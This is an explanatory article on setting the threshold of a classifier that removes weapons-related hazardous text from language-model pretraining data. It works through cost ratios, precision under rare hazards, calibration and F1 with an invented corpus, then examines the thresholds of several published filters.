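# Choosing the threshold of a hazard filter when missed documents and lost data cost different amounts

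## What does the threshold of a hazard filter decide?

A hazard filter removes dangerous text from the data on which a developer trains a language model. The main concern is text that would help someone make a biological weapon, though some filters also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A typical filter uses a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document by how hazardous it appears. The developer sets a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. No classifier separates dangerous text from harmless text perfectly, so any threshold misses some hazardous documents and removes some harmless ones. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous documents but also discards more harmless ones.

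The hazard filter discussed here screens pretraining data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as the first stage of training, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad general knowledge, which developers then refine in post-training, for instance by rewarding helpful answers and penalising harmful ones. Before pretraining, developers collect and clean the text, deleting duplicates and trying to reduce privacy and copyright violations. The hazard filter is one more pass over the same text.

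The argument for that extra pass is that a model learns specialist knowledge from specialist text. A model trained on virology papers may give better help with virology, including the parts an attacker would want. According to Bengio and colleagues, several large developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. How much such help adds to the real danger is very uncertain, since an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures.

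Developers could instead try to suppress the knowledge after training, but this has proved difficult. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing unlearning methods (further training meant to erase particular knowledge) often leave the knowledge recoverable or damage other abilities. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied filtering because a user can train the refusals out of a downloaded model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some safety filtering of pretraining data has other purposes. The filtering in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covered personal data and sexual content, and left detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

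### From a score to a decision

Chen and colleagues used the simplest arrangement, scoring every document in the corpus with a classifier and removing those above the threshold. In the two-stage version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter, a low-compute keyword search came first, and only documents containing at least two listed terms went on to the classifier. The classifier scored long documents in chunks, and the filter removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

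Each document ends up in one of four groups, depending on whether it is hazardous and whether the filter removes it. Google's online machine learning course explains these groups with a spam filter. Spam is a true positive if it goes to the spam folder and a false negative if it reaches the inbox. A legitimate message is a false positive if it goes to the spam folder and a true negative if it reaches the inbox. For a hazard filter, the positives are the hazardous documents. A false negative is a hazardous document that stays in the training data (a missed document), and a false positive is a harmless document that the filter removes (a lost document).

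Recall is the share of all hazardous documents that the filter removes. Leakage is the hazardous documents that it misses, given either as a count or as a share of all hazardous documents (one minus recall). The false positive rate is the share of all harmless documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. The base rate is the share of the corpus that is hazardous before filtering. Each threshold produces one pair of error rates, called the filter's operating point.

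Often nobody can say clearly which documents are hazardous, although all of this assumes that somebody can. Whether a text is harmful depends partly on context, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and much relevant science is dual-use, meaning it serves medicine as well as weapons. Even with an agreed definition, labelled examples may not exist. Chen and colleagues had none, so they prompted language models to write harmful and harmless documents and tested their classifiers on those. When they added the classifier that did best on these synthetic documents to the filter as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on questions about dangerous weapons, although they had hoped it would score lower. They suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. An operating point measured on a test set is therefore an estimate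 of how the filter behaves on the corpus, and that estimate is sometimes poor.

### An invented corpus

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe a real filter. Suppose a corpus holds 100 million documents, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are hazardous. The corpus size is realistic, since the main pretraining corpus of O'Brien and colleagues held 409,935,485 documents. One classifier scores every document, and the developer considers three thresholds, called points A, B and C from highest to lowest.

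| | Point A | Point B | Point C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Hazardous documents removed | 80,000 | 95,000 | 99,000 |
| Missed documents | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost documents | 199,800 | 999,000 | 4,995,000 |
| All documents removed | 279,800 | 1,094,000 | 5,094,000 |
| Precision | about 29% | about 9% | about 2% |

All three columns use the same classifier with different thresholds. Moving the threshold only changes how the classifier's mistakes divide between missed and lost documents. To reduce both kinds of mistake at once, the developer would need a better classifier. For instance, one that reached 95% recall at a false positive rate of 0.2% would miss as few documents as point B and lose as few as point A.

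### Why precision is low when hazards are rare

At point B, about 91% of the documents the filter removes are harmless, even though its error rates would look good on most test reports. It catches 95 of every 100 hazardous documents and wrongly removes one harmless document in a hundred. But harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1, so one percent of them is 999,000 documents, roughly ten times the number of hazardous documents in the corpus.

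Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Among the removed documents, the odds of hazardous to harmless are (r / f) × π / (1 − π). The filter determines r / f, which is 95 at point B, and the corpus determines π / (1 − π), which is 1/999 here. Their product is about 0.095, or one hazardous document for every ten and a half harmless ones. At the same threshold, the filter's precision would be 99% if half the corpus were hazardous, 49% at a base rate of 1%, and below 1% at a base rate of 0.01%. To reach 50% precision in the invented corpus while keeping recall at 95%, the filter would have to wrongly remove fewer than one in a thousand harmless documents.

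Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, use twenty items to show that precision depends on the proportion of positives. Their classifier has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 in both of the cases they compare. Its precision is 0.6 with ten positives and ten negatives, but drops to 0.33 with five positives and fifteen negatives.

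This makes it risky to apply a test set's precision to a corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had a precision of 44% on a test set where about 36% of documents belonged to the target class. The same list flagged only 8.42% of documents in their pretraining corpus, so the target class must be much rarer there. The false positive rate may also differ, because many of the harmless test documents were biology papers, which are harder to distinguish from the target class than an average web page is.

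Accuracy, the share of all documents that the filter classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. In the invented corpus, accuracy is 99.0% at point B but 99.9% if the developer keeps every document, so a developer who chose by accuracy would use no filter.

### Two pictures of one filter

Analysts usually plot all the possible thresholds instead of listing a few. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows recall against the false positive rate. If a classifier scored documents at random, its curve would follow the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A good classifier's curve bends towards the top left corner. Points A, B and C are all close to that corner, so the invented filter looks excellent on a ROC plot.

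A precision–recall curve shows precision against recall. Random scoring gives a flat line at the base rate, 0.1% in the example, and precision at the three points falls steeply from 29% to 2%. The same filter now looks poor. Saito and Rehmsmeier explain that, once the base rate is fixed, each point on the ROC curve corresponds to exactly one point on the precision–recall curve. They still prefer the precision–recall plot for rare positives because, they argue, readers of a ROC plot tend to misjudge how many false alarms a small false positive rate implies. Their concern is fair, since the difference between 199,800 and 999,000 lost documents takes up less than one percent of the horizontal axis on a ROC plot of the invented filter.

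McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject as a general rule some researchers' view that the area under the precision–recall curve is the better single measure whenever positives are rare. Among other problems, they show that the area can unduly favour improvements within subgroups where positives are more common. When two classifiers' curves cross, according to *Resolving power* (2023), the area under the precision–recall curve favours the classifier that does better at low false positive rates. A developer of a hazard filter who wants to catch 99% of hazardous documents may well end up at a high false positive rate, where the other classifier could be better. The measured curve is also imprecise when positives are few, as they normally are here. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the invented corpus would contain about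 ten hazardous ones. The area can help a developer compare classifiers, but because it averages over thresholds, it doesn't show which threshold to choose.

### What the score itself means

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the document is hazardous only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it equals the true probability. Among documents with a calibrated score of 0.1, one in ten is hazardous. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to rank hazardous documents above harmless ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide for medicine, recommends assessing the two separately, since miscalibrated predictions can lead doctors to treat too many patients or too few. Both curves described above depend only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated classifier can have very good curves.

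The rarity of hazardous documents can also make a classifier's scores misleading as probabilities. Suppose the scores are calibrated for a training set in which half the documents are hazardous. Hazardous documents are far rarer in the invented corpus, so if each kind of document looks the same in both sets, the odds behind each score shrink by a factor of 999. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%, and a score of 0.99 to about 9%. Real training sets do have this kind of imbalance. In the one that O'Brien and colleagues built, about a third of the documents belonged to the target class. The shift matters little to a developer who picks an operating point from a curve measured on representative documents, but it matters a great deal to one who calculates the threshold from the costs of the two errors, because that calculation needs probabilities.

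### Does low precision make a filter wrong?

A precision of 9% can be acceptable when false positives do little harm. It means that about ten of every eleven documents removed are harmless. That ratio would be a serious problem if the police were arresting people, but losing a document matters less. At point B the developer loses 1% of the harmless text and can often replace it. Chen and colleagues, for example, drew on a larger initial pool so that their filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. The advice in Google's course is to favour recall when false negatives do more harm than false positives. O'Brien and colleagues openly chose to filter too much in order to miss less.

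However, the lost 1% comes disproportionately from neighbouring fields, because those documents resemble hazardous text. The keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues included "memory b cells" and "taq dna polymerase", which are everyday terms in immunology and molecular biology. If the invented corpus contained two million harmless biology documents and all the documents lost at point B were among them, the filter would remove half of the harmless biology in the corpus, even though the overall loss would still be 1% and precision would still be 9%.

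Precision doesn't measure how much harm each kind of error does. At point B, the filter removes about 10.5 harmless documents for each hazardous one. As a crude simplification, assume that all hazardous documents are equally dangerous and all harmless ones equally useful. Point B is then better than no filter if missing a hazardous document does more than 10.5 times as much harm as losing a harmless one. Point C, with a precision of 2%, is better than no filter if that ratio is above about 50. But point C also has to be better than point B, and moving from B to C removes 4,000 more hazardous documents along with 3,996,000 more harmless ones.

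## If the two costs were known, where should the threshold go?

Whether to move from point B to point C depends on how much worse a missed document is than a lost one. The cost ratio, R, is the cost of a missed document, C(miss), divided by the cost of a lost one, C(loss). At R = 100, leaving one hazardous document in the training data does as much harm as discarding 100 harmless ones. R is hard to estimate, but a developer who had a figure for it could find the best threshold with a few lines of algebra.

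### The rule for one document

Take a document that is hazardous with probability p. Keeping it is a mistake with probability p, so keeping it costs p × C(miss) on average. Removing it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so removing it costs (1 − p) × C(loss) on average. Removal is the cheaper choice when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(loss).

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × C(miss) gives a condition on the odds, p / (1 − p) > 1 / R. Solving for p gives the threshold:

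p > C(loss) / (C(loss) + C(miss)) = 1 / (1 + R).

If the two costs are equal, the threshold should be 0.5, which is also the default in much classification software. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide for the scikit-learn software library, warns that this default is most likely not the best choice for a user's task. The threshold falls to 0.1 at R = 9 and to 0.01 at R = 99. A developer with R = 99 should therefore remove a document that has a 98% chance of being harmless.

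Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the formula in a more general form, in which correct decisions can also have costs. The threshold then depends on the difference in cost between keeping and removing each kind of document. This matters for dual-use text. A model may also learn ordinary virology from a hazardous virology paper, so C(miss) should be the harm of keeping the paper minus that benefit. Multiplying every cost by the same number changes no decision, so the developer needs only the ratio of the two costs and can measure them in any unit.

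Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. His example is the cost table for a well-known set of German loan data, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid. He argues that every refusal should have the same entry, because refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the customer is. The mistake doesn't move the threshold, since the wrong decision still costs 5 more than the right one for a customer who would default and 1 more for a customer who would repay. But it distorts the totals when the bank compares two groups of customers. A developer could make the same mistake when comparing the total cost of filtering two different corpora.

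The rule is older than machine learning and comes from signal detection theory, which describes observers deciding from noisy evidence whether a signal is present. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* cites papers from 1954 for the theory and a 1966 book by Green and Swets for its ideal observer, who always picks the answer with the higher expected value. That observer answers "yes" when the odds of a signal exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which for a hazard filter is 1 / R. One of Landy's examples is an airport baggage screener, who faces the same conflict as a hazard filter. A false alarm leads to a search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss may let a bomb onto a plane, so the costs favour stopping a bag on weak evidence. But bombs are very rare, which favours requiring strong evidence.

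### What happens to the base rate

The formula 1 / (1 + R) doesn't contain the base rate, although the rarity of hazardous documents had such a large effect on precision. The base rate is already inside p. By Bayes' theorem,

p / (1 − p) = L × π / (1 − π),

where π is the base rate and L is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common this kind of text is among hazardous documents than among harmless ones. A calibrated score combines L and π, so a developer who has one needs only R. A developer who works with L directly has to put the base rate back, and should remove a document when

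L > (1 − π) / (πR).

In the invented corpus the right-hand side is 999 / R.

The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives the example of a disease for which early detection adds half a year of life and a false positive takes away 0.05 years, so R is 10. The threshold on the probability of disease is then 1/11, about 9%, in any population. When 10% of the people screened have the disease, the best cutoff on the test detects 80% of cases and has a false positive rate of 17%. When only 1% have it, the best cutoff detects 42% of cases and has a false positive rate of 1%. A patient in the second population needs a much more abnormal test result to reach the same 9% probability.

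The rule doesn't require a good classifier either. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, a 2015 paper, proves that someone who sees only a calibrated score can't do better than this threshold, however crude the score is. In an extreme case, a classifier gives every document in the invented corpus a score of 0.001. Its scores are calibrated but useless for telling documents apart. The developer should then keep the whole corpus if R is below 999 and delete it all if R is higher.

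### Correcting the scores

A developer can correct scores that a training set rich in hazardous text has inflated. If π₀ is the hazardous share of the training set, the correction multiplies the odds behind each score by

k = [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

Elkan proved a version of this for two classes, and *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the formula for any number. Written for the probability itself, it is

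p(corpus) = kp / (kp + 1 − p),

where p on the right is the uncorrected score.

Suppose a third of the training documents were hazardous, roughly as in O'Brien and colleagues' set. For the invented corpus, k is then 1/499.5, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%. The developer can move the threshold on the uncorrected score to 1 / (1 + kR) instead of correcting every score. With R = 100, that threshold is 0.83. A developer who forgot the correction would use 1/101, or about 0.01, which would be right only if R were almost 50,000. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in the other direction. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, then used where positives are four times as common as negatives, its threshold should be 0.2 instead of 0.5.

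The correction assumes that the training set and the corpus differ only in their proportions of hazardous and harmless documents, so documents of each kind must look the same in both. That is doubtful when many of the harmless training examples are biology papers and most of the corpus is ordinary web text. The scores must also have been calibrated for the training set. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) reports that modern neural networks don't meet this condition, but that calibrating the network first made the correction competitive with methods that retrain it.

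A moderate error in the predicted probability can cancel the benefit of a well-chosen threshold. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a screening example in which a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. One group of patients has a 40% chance of disease and should count as positive. An overconfident model puts their chance at 22.9%, below the threshold, and the 17.4% saving in expected cost is lost.

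Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the scores don't have to be right everywhere. The decisions are still the best ones if the true probability of being hazardous is above the threshold for documents that score above it, and below the threshold for those that score below it. But a hazard filter's threshold may be a probability of 1% or less, where checking calibration takes many labelled documents. If a developer labelled 1,000 documents that had scored 0.01, about ten should turn out to be hazardous, but chance alone would often make that seven or thirteen.

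Developers can also choose a threshold without relying on probabilities. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a method that tries each possible threshold on labelled validation data, adds up the costs and keeps the one with the lowest total. This works for any classifier that ranks documents well. Elkan recommends something similar for naive Bayes classifiers, whose rankings tend to be right even though their probabilities are too extreme. The validation data must resemble the corpus, or the developer must weight them so that hazardous documents count for their true share.

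### The same rule on the ROC curve

A developer who has only a measured ROC curve can apply the rule through its slope. Suppose a slightly lower threshold raises recall by Δr and the false positive rate by Δf. Per document in the corpus, the change prevents πΔr misses and adds (1 − π)Δf losses. It is worth making if R × πΔr is larger than (1 − π)Δf, or

Δr / Δf > (1 − π) / (πR).

On a smooth curve that flattens as it rises, the developer should lower the threshold until the slope falls to the value on the right. This is the likelihood-ratio rule again, because the slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of a document scoring exactly at that threshold. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) explain this in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* and report that thresholds in practical diagnosis correspond to slopes between about 5 and 1/5. In the invented corpus the best slope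 is 999 / R, so R would have to reach 200 for the slope to fall to 5. At lower values of R, the best operating point is further down the steep bottom left of the curve, where diagnosticians seldom work.

With three measured points, the developer can compare the steps between them. Going from no filter to point A removes 80,000 hazardous documents and loses 199,800 harmless ones, or about 2.5 for each miss prevented. Moving from A to B prevents another 15,000 misses and loses another 799,200 harmless documents, or about 53 for each miss prevented. Moving from B to C loses 999 for each miss prevented. Among the three points, A is best when R is below 53, B when R is between 53 and 999, and C when R is above 999. If the developer can also choose to use no filter, that is better than A when R is below 2.5.

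The table gives the total cost of each choice, counted in lost documents. Each entry is R times the number of missed documents plus the number of lost documents.

| | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 200,000,000 |
| Point A | 219,800 | 399,800 | 2,199,800 | 40,199,800 |
| Point B | 1,004,000 | 1,049,000 | 1,499,000 | 10,999,000 |
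| Point C | 4,996,000 | 5,005,000 | 5,095,000 | 6,995,000 |

At R = 100, a developer who compared point C only with having no filter would choose C, even though its cost is more than three times that of B. The average cost of a filter's removals can look reasonable even when the last few million removals add more cost than they avoid.

Those last removals are no better targeted than random deletion. The four million documents between the thresholds for B and C include 4,000 hazardous ones, or 0.1%, which is the base rate, so the slope of the ROC curve between the two points is exactly 1. If R were above 999, deleting random documents would therefore also be worthwhile by this accounting. Deleting everything that remains after point C would prevent the last 1,000 misses and lose 94,905,000 documents. By the formula, even that is worthwhile once R exceeds about 95,000, because the formula assumes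 that each lost document costs the same however many have already gone, which stops being true long before the corpus is empty.

Some operating points are also not the best choice at any cost ratio. Suppose B had a recall of only 81%, with the same false positive rate. Moving from A to B would then lose 799 documents for each miss prevented, while moving from B to C would lose only 222. Any developer willing to accept the loss in moving from A to B would therefore gain by continuing to C, so B would never be the best of the three.

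### What F1 assumes about the costs

Developers often avoid naming a cost ratio by choosing the threshold that gives the best summary score, but a summary score has a cost ratio built in. Accuracy weights both errors equally, which is why keeping every document gave the highest accuracy in the invented corpus and has the lowest cost in the table at R = 1.

F1 is a common choice when positives are rare. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low. In terms of counts,

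F1 = 2 × (hazardous documents removed) / (all documents removed + all hazardous documents).

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that with calibrated scores the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can achieve. Removing one more document with score p adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, on average, 2p to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1, which means p > F1 / 2.

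Setting F1 / 2 equal to 1 / (1 + R) gives the implied cost ratio, R = 2 / F1 − 1. If a classifier's best F1 is 0.9, the implied R is 1.2, so its developer is treating a missed document as only 1.2 times as bad as a lost one. If the best F1 is 0.5, the implied R is 3. In the invented corpus, F1 is 0.42 at point A, 0.16 at B and 0.04 at C. The highest F1 is therefore at least 0.42, and the implied R is at most about 3.7. Few people who worry about biological weapons would accept a ratio that low if it were stated openly.

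The implied ratio R also falls when a developer improves the classifier and tunes it for F1 again, even though misses are just as harmful as before. Lipton and colleagues show that the threshold that maximises expected F1 also depends on the other documents in the batch. A document with a probability of 0.1 may count as positive in one batch, but in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the threshold rises to about one third and the same document counts as negative. They also show that if a classifier has no information, labelling every document positive maximises expected F1, so a hazard filter tuned this way would delete the whole corpus.

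F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, β, and higher values favour recall:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × (hazardous documents removed) / (all documents removed + β² × all hazardous documents).

The cost ratio implied by maximising F-beta depends on the classifier's best score as well as on β, so neither β nor β² can be read as the ratio. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that a threshold on the true probability can maximise F-beta. Applying the argument used for F1 gives a threshold of F-beta / (1 + β²), where F-beta is the best value the classifier achieves. The implied cost ratio, R, is then (1 + β²) / F-beta − 1. This equals β² only when F-beta is 1, meaning that the classifier makes no mistakes and the costs don't matter. With β = 2, for example, R is 5.25 for a classifier whose best score is 0.8 and 9 for one whose best score is 0.5.

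In the invented corpus, F-beta is higher at B than at A once β² passes about 41, but B has the lower actual cost only when R is above 53. The gap is modest here, but it would differ for another classifier or base rate. A developer who wants a certain R has no reason to use F-beta to set the threshold. As *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes, finding the best F-beta means trying many thresholds, while expected cost gives the threshold directly when the scores are calibrated.

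### When some documents matter more than others

The calculation so far uses the same two costs for every document. But a complete laboratory protocol is presumably far more dangerous than a news story that mentions a pathogen, and the only clear explanation of an immunology method is worth more than another copy of a product page. Elkan's formula applies to one document at a time, so each document can have its own cost ratio R and its own threshold of 1 / (1 + R).

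Elkan illustrates this with credit card fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment was fraudulent, because that may prevent further fraud, and loses it $20 if the payment was legitimate, because that annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 payment if the probability is above about 4%.

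A hazard filter could use a few broad classes in the same way. If R were 1,000 for detailed protocols and 10 for news reports, the thresholds would be 0.1% and 9%. One classifier could serve both classes if something else sorted the documents into them. However, the developer must estimate costs for documents nobody has read. In the newsletter item *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, Elkan (2001) summarised work with Zadrozny on systems that must learn to estimate both the costs and the probabilities for new cases.

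Separate thresholds still treat documents as independent. If the corpus contains ten copies of a dangerous protocol, removing nine may achieve little, and removing the last may be worth more than removing the other nine together. Removing duplicates before filtering reduces this problem, though paraphrases and overlapping papers remain.

### When a second reviewer is worth the money

A developer could settle the clear cases with a score that takes little compute and send uncertain documents to a human expert or a larger model. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises traditional cost-sensitive methods for forcing a decision on every case, even when the prediction is too uncertain for a safe automatic decision. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds at once when several graded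 actions are available. A hazard filter would need two thresholds, removing documents that score above the upper one, keeping those below the lower one and sending the rest for review.

Suppose first that the reviewer is always right, and measure all costs in lost harmless documents. If a document is hazardous with probability p and keeping a hazardous document costs R, then keeping the document costs pR on average, removing it costs 1 − p, and reviewing it costs v. Review costs least when v is smaller than both pR and 1 − p, so p must lie between v / R and 1 − v. With R = 100 and v = 0.1, the developer should review every document whose probability of being hazardous is between 0.1% and 90%. Without review, the filter would have a single threshold of about 1%. Within the review range, the reviewer saves harmless documents above that threshold and catches hazardous documents below it.

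Review saves the most at the single threshold, 1 / (1 + R), where keeping and removing a document both cost R / (1 + R). No document is worth reviewing unless the review cost, v, is below that amount. When R is large, a review must cost less than about one lost harmless document. Even a very high cost of misses doesn't justify reviews that cost more than this, because the developer can always prevent a miss by deleting the document.

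In the invented corpus, 814,200 documents have scores between the thresholds for A and B, and 15,000 of them are hazardous. A developer at point B removes them all. A perfect reviewer would save the 799,200 harmless ones, which is worthwhile if reviewing a document costs less than about 98% of what losing a harmless one costs. If an expert took one minute per document, reviewing them all would take 13,570 hours. Human review therefore makes sense only if an average harmless document in that group is worth at least about a minute of an expert's time. That seems unlikely for a typical web page and quite possible for a scientific paper. Using a larger model as the reviewer could be much cheaper per document, and the keyword stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter makes the same kind of saving one step earlier.

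Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer catches a share a of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes a share b of the harmless ones, review can pay only when

v < (a − b) × R / (1 + R).

Both shares must be measured on the uncertain documents that the reviewer would see, which are harder than average. A reviewer who catches 90% and wrongly removes 20% could be worth at most about 0.7 of a lost document per review. The range of documents worth reviewing also shrinks. With R = 100 and v = 0.1, it runs from about 0.3% to 6.5%, whereas a perfect reviewer's range went up to 90%. Above 6.5%, the reviewer would put back too many hazardous documents, so the developer does better to remove all documents in that range unread.

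## What thresholds have published filters used, and what costs do they imply?

The rule p > 1 / (1 + R) can also be used to infer R from a threshold. If a developer removes every document that scores above a threshold t, and the scores are calibrated, the developer is treating a missed document as 1 / t − 1 times as bad as a lost one. A few research teams have published enough about their filters for this calculation. They chose their thresholds by other means, such as the share of data removed, the trained model's test results or F1. The calculation therefore gives the value of R that would justify each threshold, which may differ from what the researchers believed.

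### A keyword list followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues' filter targets proxy knowledge, which is relatively harmless knowledge close to a dangerous field. They took their labelled examples from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about such knowledge. Its creators also collected 24,453 papers that contain the knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. A typical target document is therefore a virology paper rather than instructions for a weapon, which affects how much harm to assign to missing one.

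To build the keyword list, the researchers had the language model Llama 3.3 70B extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the target papers. The model then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk when read alone. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology. After trying several limits on validation data, they kept the 6,178 terms for which target papers account for at least 40% of occurrences. The list doesn't give a score, but the 40% limit and the requirement of two terms per document serve as its threshold.

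The keyword list's precision of 44.02% comes from a mixed test set of 30,330 documents, on which it had a recall of 98.21% and wrongly flagged about 69% of the harmless documents. On the pretraining corpus, it flagged 8.42% of all documents, so its false positive rate there can't be much above 8%. The rate is higher on the test set partly because the set contains many biology papers, and partly because the researchers sampled web pages that the list had already flagged. These pages make up a third of the harmless test documents, and all of them are necessarily false positives.

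The list had flagged every web page in the test set, so the test can't show which web pages the list misses. The 98.21% recall therefore describes research papers and rewritten versions of them, and the researchers took their terms from the same kind of paper. Recall on forum posts or lecture notes could be much lower.

The second stage is a ModernBERT-Large classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 documents, 34% of them in the target class. Because almost all the original examples were papers, they had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, articles and exams. They also added about 75,000 flagged web pages, labeled by Llama 3.3 70B, across the training, validation and test sets. Of these pages, 11.4% belonged to the target class.

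That last figure allows a rough estimate of error rates on the corpus itself, which O'Brien and colleagues did not measure because labelling enough documents was too difficult. If the sampled pages are typical and the labels are right, the keyword list's precision on web text is about 11%, meaning it flags nearly eight harmless documents for each target document. Under the same assumptions, about 1% of the pretraining corpus belongs to the target class.

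O'Brien and colleagues tried the keyword list both alone and with the classifier. The annealing data, used in the last stage of pretraining, is a smaller and more scientific collection of about 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The list alone removed 9.36% of the annealing documents, and adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 reduced this to 4.96%. They report that they settled on this threshold, which removed about 5% of the annealing data, and that they did little tuning for fear of overfitting. Because the threshold is an unusual number and the percentage is a round one, it seems likely that they started from the percentage. They also trained a variant with a threshold of 0.5, which removed 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Of every 100 annealing documents that the keyword list flagged, the classifier removed 53 at the lower threshold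 and 22 at the higher one.

The documents removed at the 0.0105 threshold included an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the COVID-19 pandemic, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The filter also removed abstracts about hepatitis B and Crohn's disease. Losing the oil story does a model almost no harm, while medical abstracts have some value, but the single threshold treats them alike. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their false positive rates are probably high.

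### A threshold chosen by training models

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic built several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned a small language model on text labelled harmful or harmless, and prompted a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules about what to flag. A third method flagged a document if a model specialised in weapons text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. The team also tried a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, and a list of dangerous names.

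On synthetic test documents, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.96 and a small fine-tuned model had 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the small model did the main filtering.

To choose an operating point, the team trained models on data filtered at different thresholds and tested each model on dangerous and harmless subjects. They highlight a threshold of 0.939, at which scores on weapons questions fell and no harmless subject showed a significant drop. This approach judges the filter by what the developer wants from it and needs no calibrated probabilities, but it is expensive because each threshold requires another training run.

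The trained models' scores don't measure the filter's error rates, though. The team read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched the content it wanted to remove. That is evidence of good precision, but reading flagged documents can't show how many hazardous ones the filter missed. The text of the team's post also doesn't give the share of the corpus removed at a threshold of 0.939.

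### Thresholds from F1 and from a data budget

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to stop models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They compared a filter for whole documents with a filter for single tokens. The token filter keeps the document but skips training on its medical tokens, and one version also hides those tokens from the model.

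The language model Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the training data for the document filter. To label tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, which another model can describe in words. They found 600 features with medical descriptions and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active on it. They also labelled a neighbouring token if at least one feature was active on it, so that a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" would receive the label. The autoencoder took too much compute to run on the full corpus, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. On web documents, the token classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 and the document classifier 0.941.

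By default, Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1 on held-out documents from their pretraining corpus. They describe this as the fairest way to balance precision and recall, and it is a sensible convention for comparing two filters. In other experiments, they set the threshold by the share of tokens it would remove, from 3% to 50%. They also argue that developers with a poor classifier can lower the threshold until recall is very high, if they can train a large enough model on the remaining data.

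Glarou and Jaggi (2026) set their threshold by a data budget in *DETER*, which also used medicine as the target. They ranked documents by medical content with a classifier, then removed documents from the top of the ranking until these made up 20% of all tokens. They used a stricter cutoff, the top 5% of tokens, to choose negative examples, which they periodically trained the model to predict less well. Using a harmless document as a negative example probably does more damage than removing it, so it makes sense to require a higher score.

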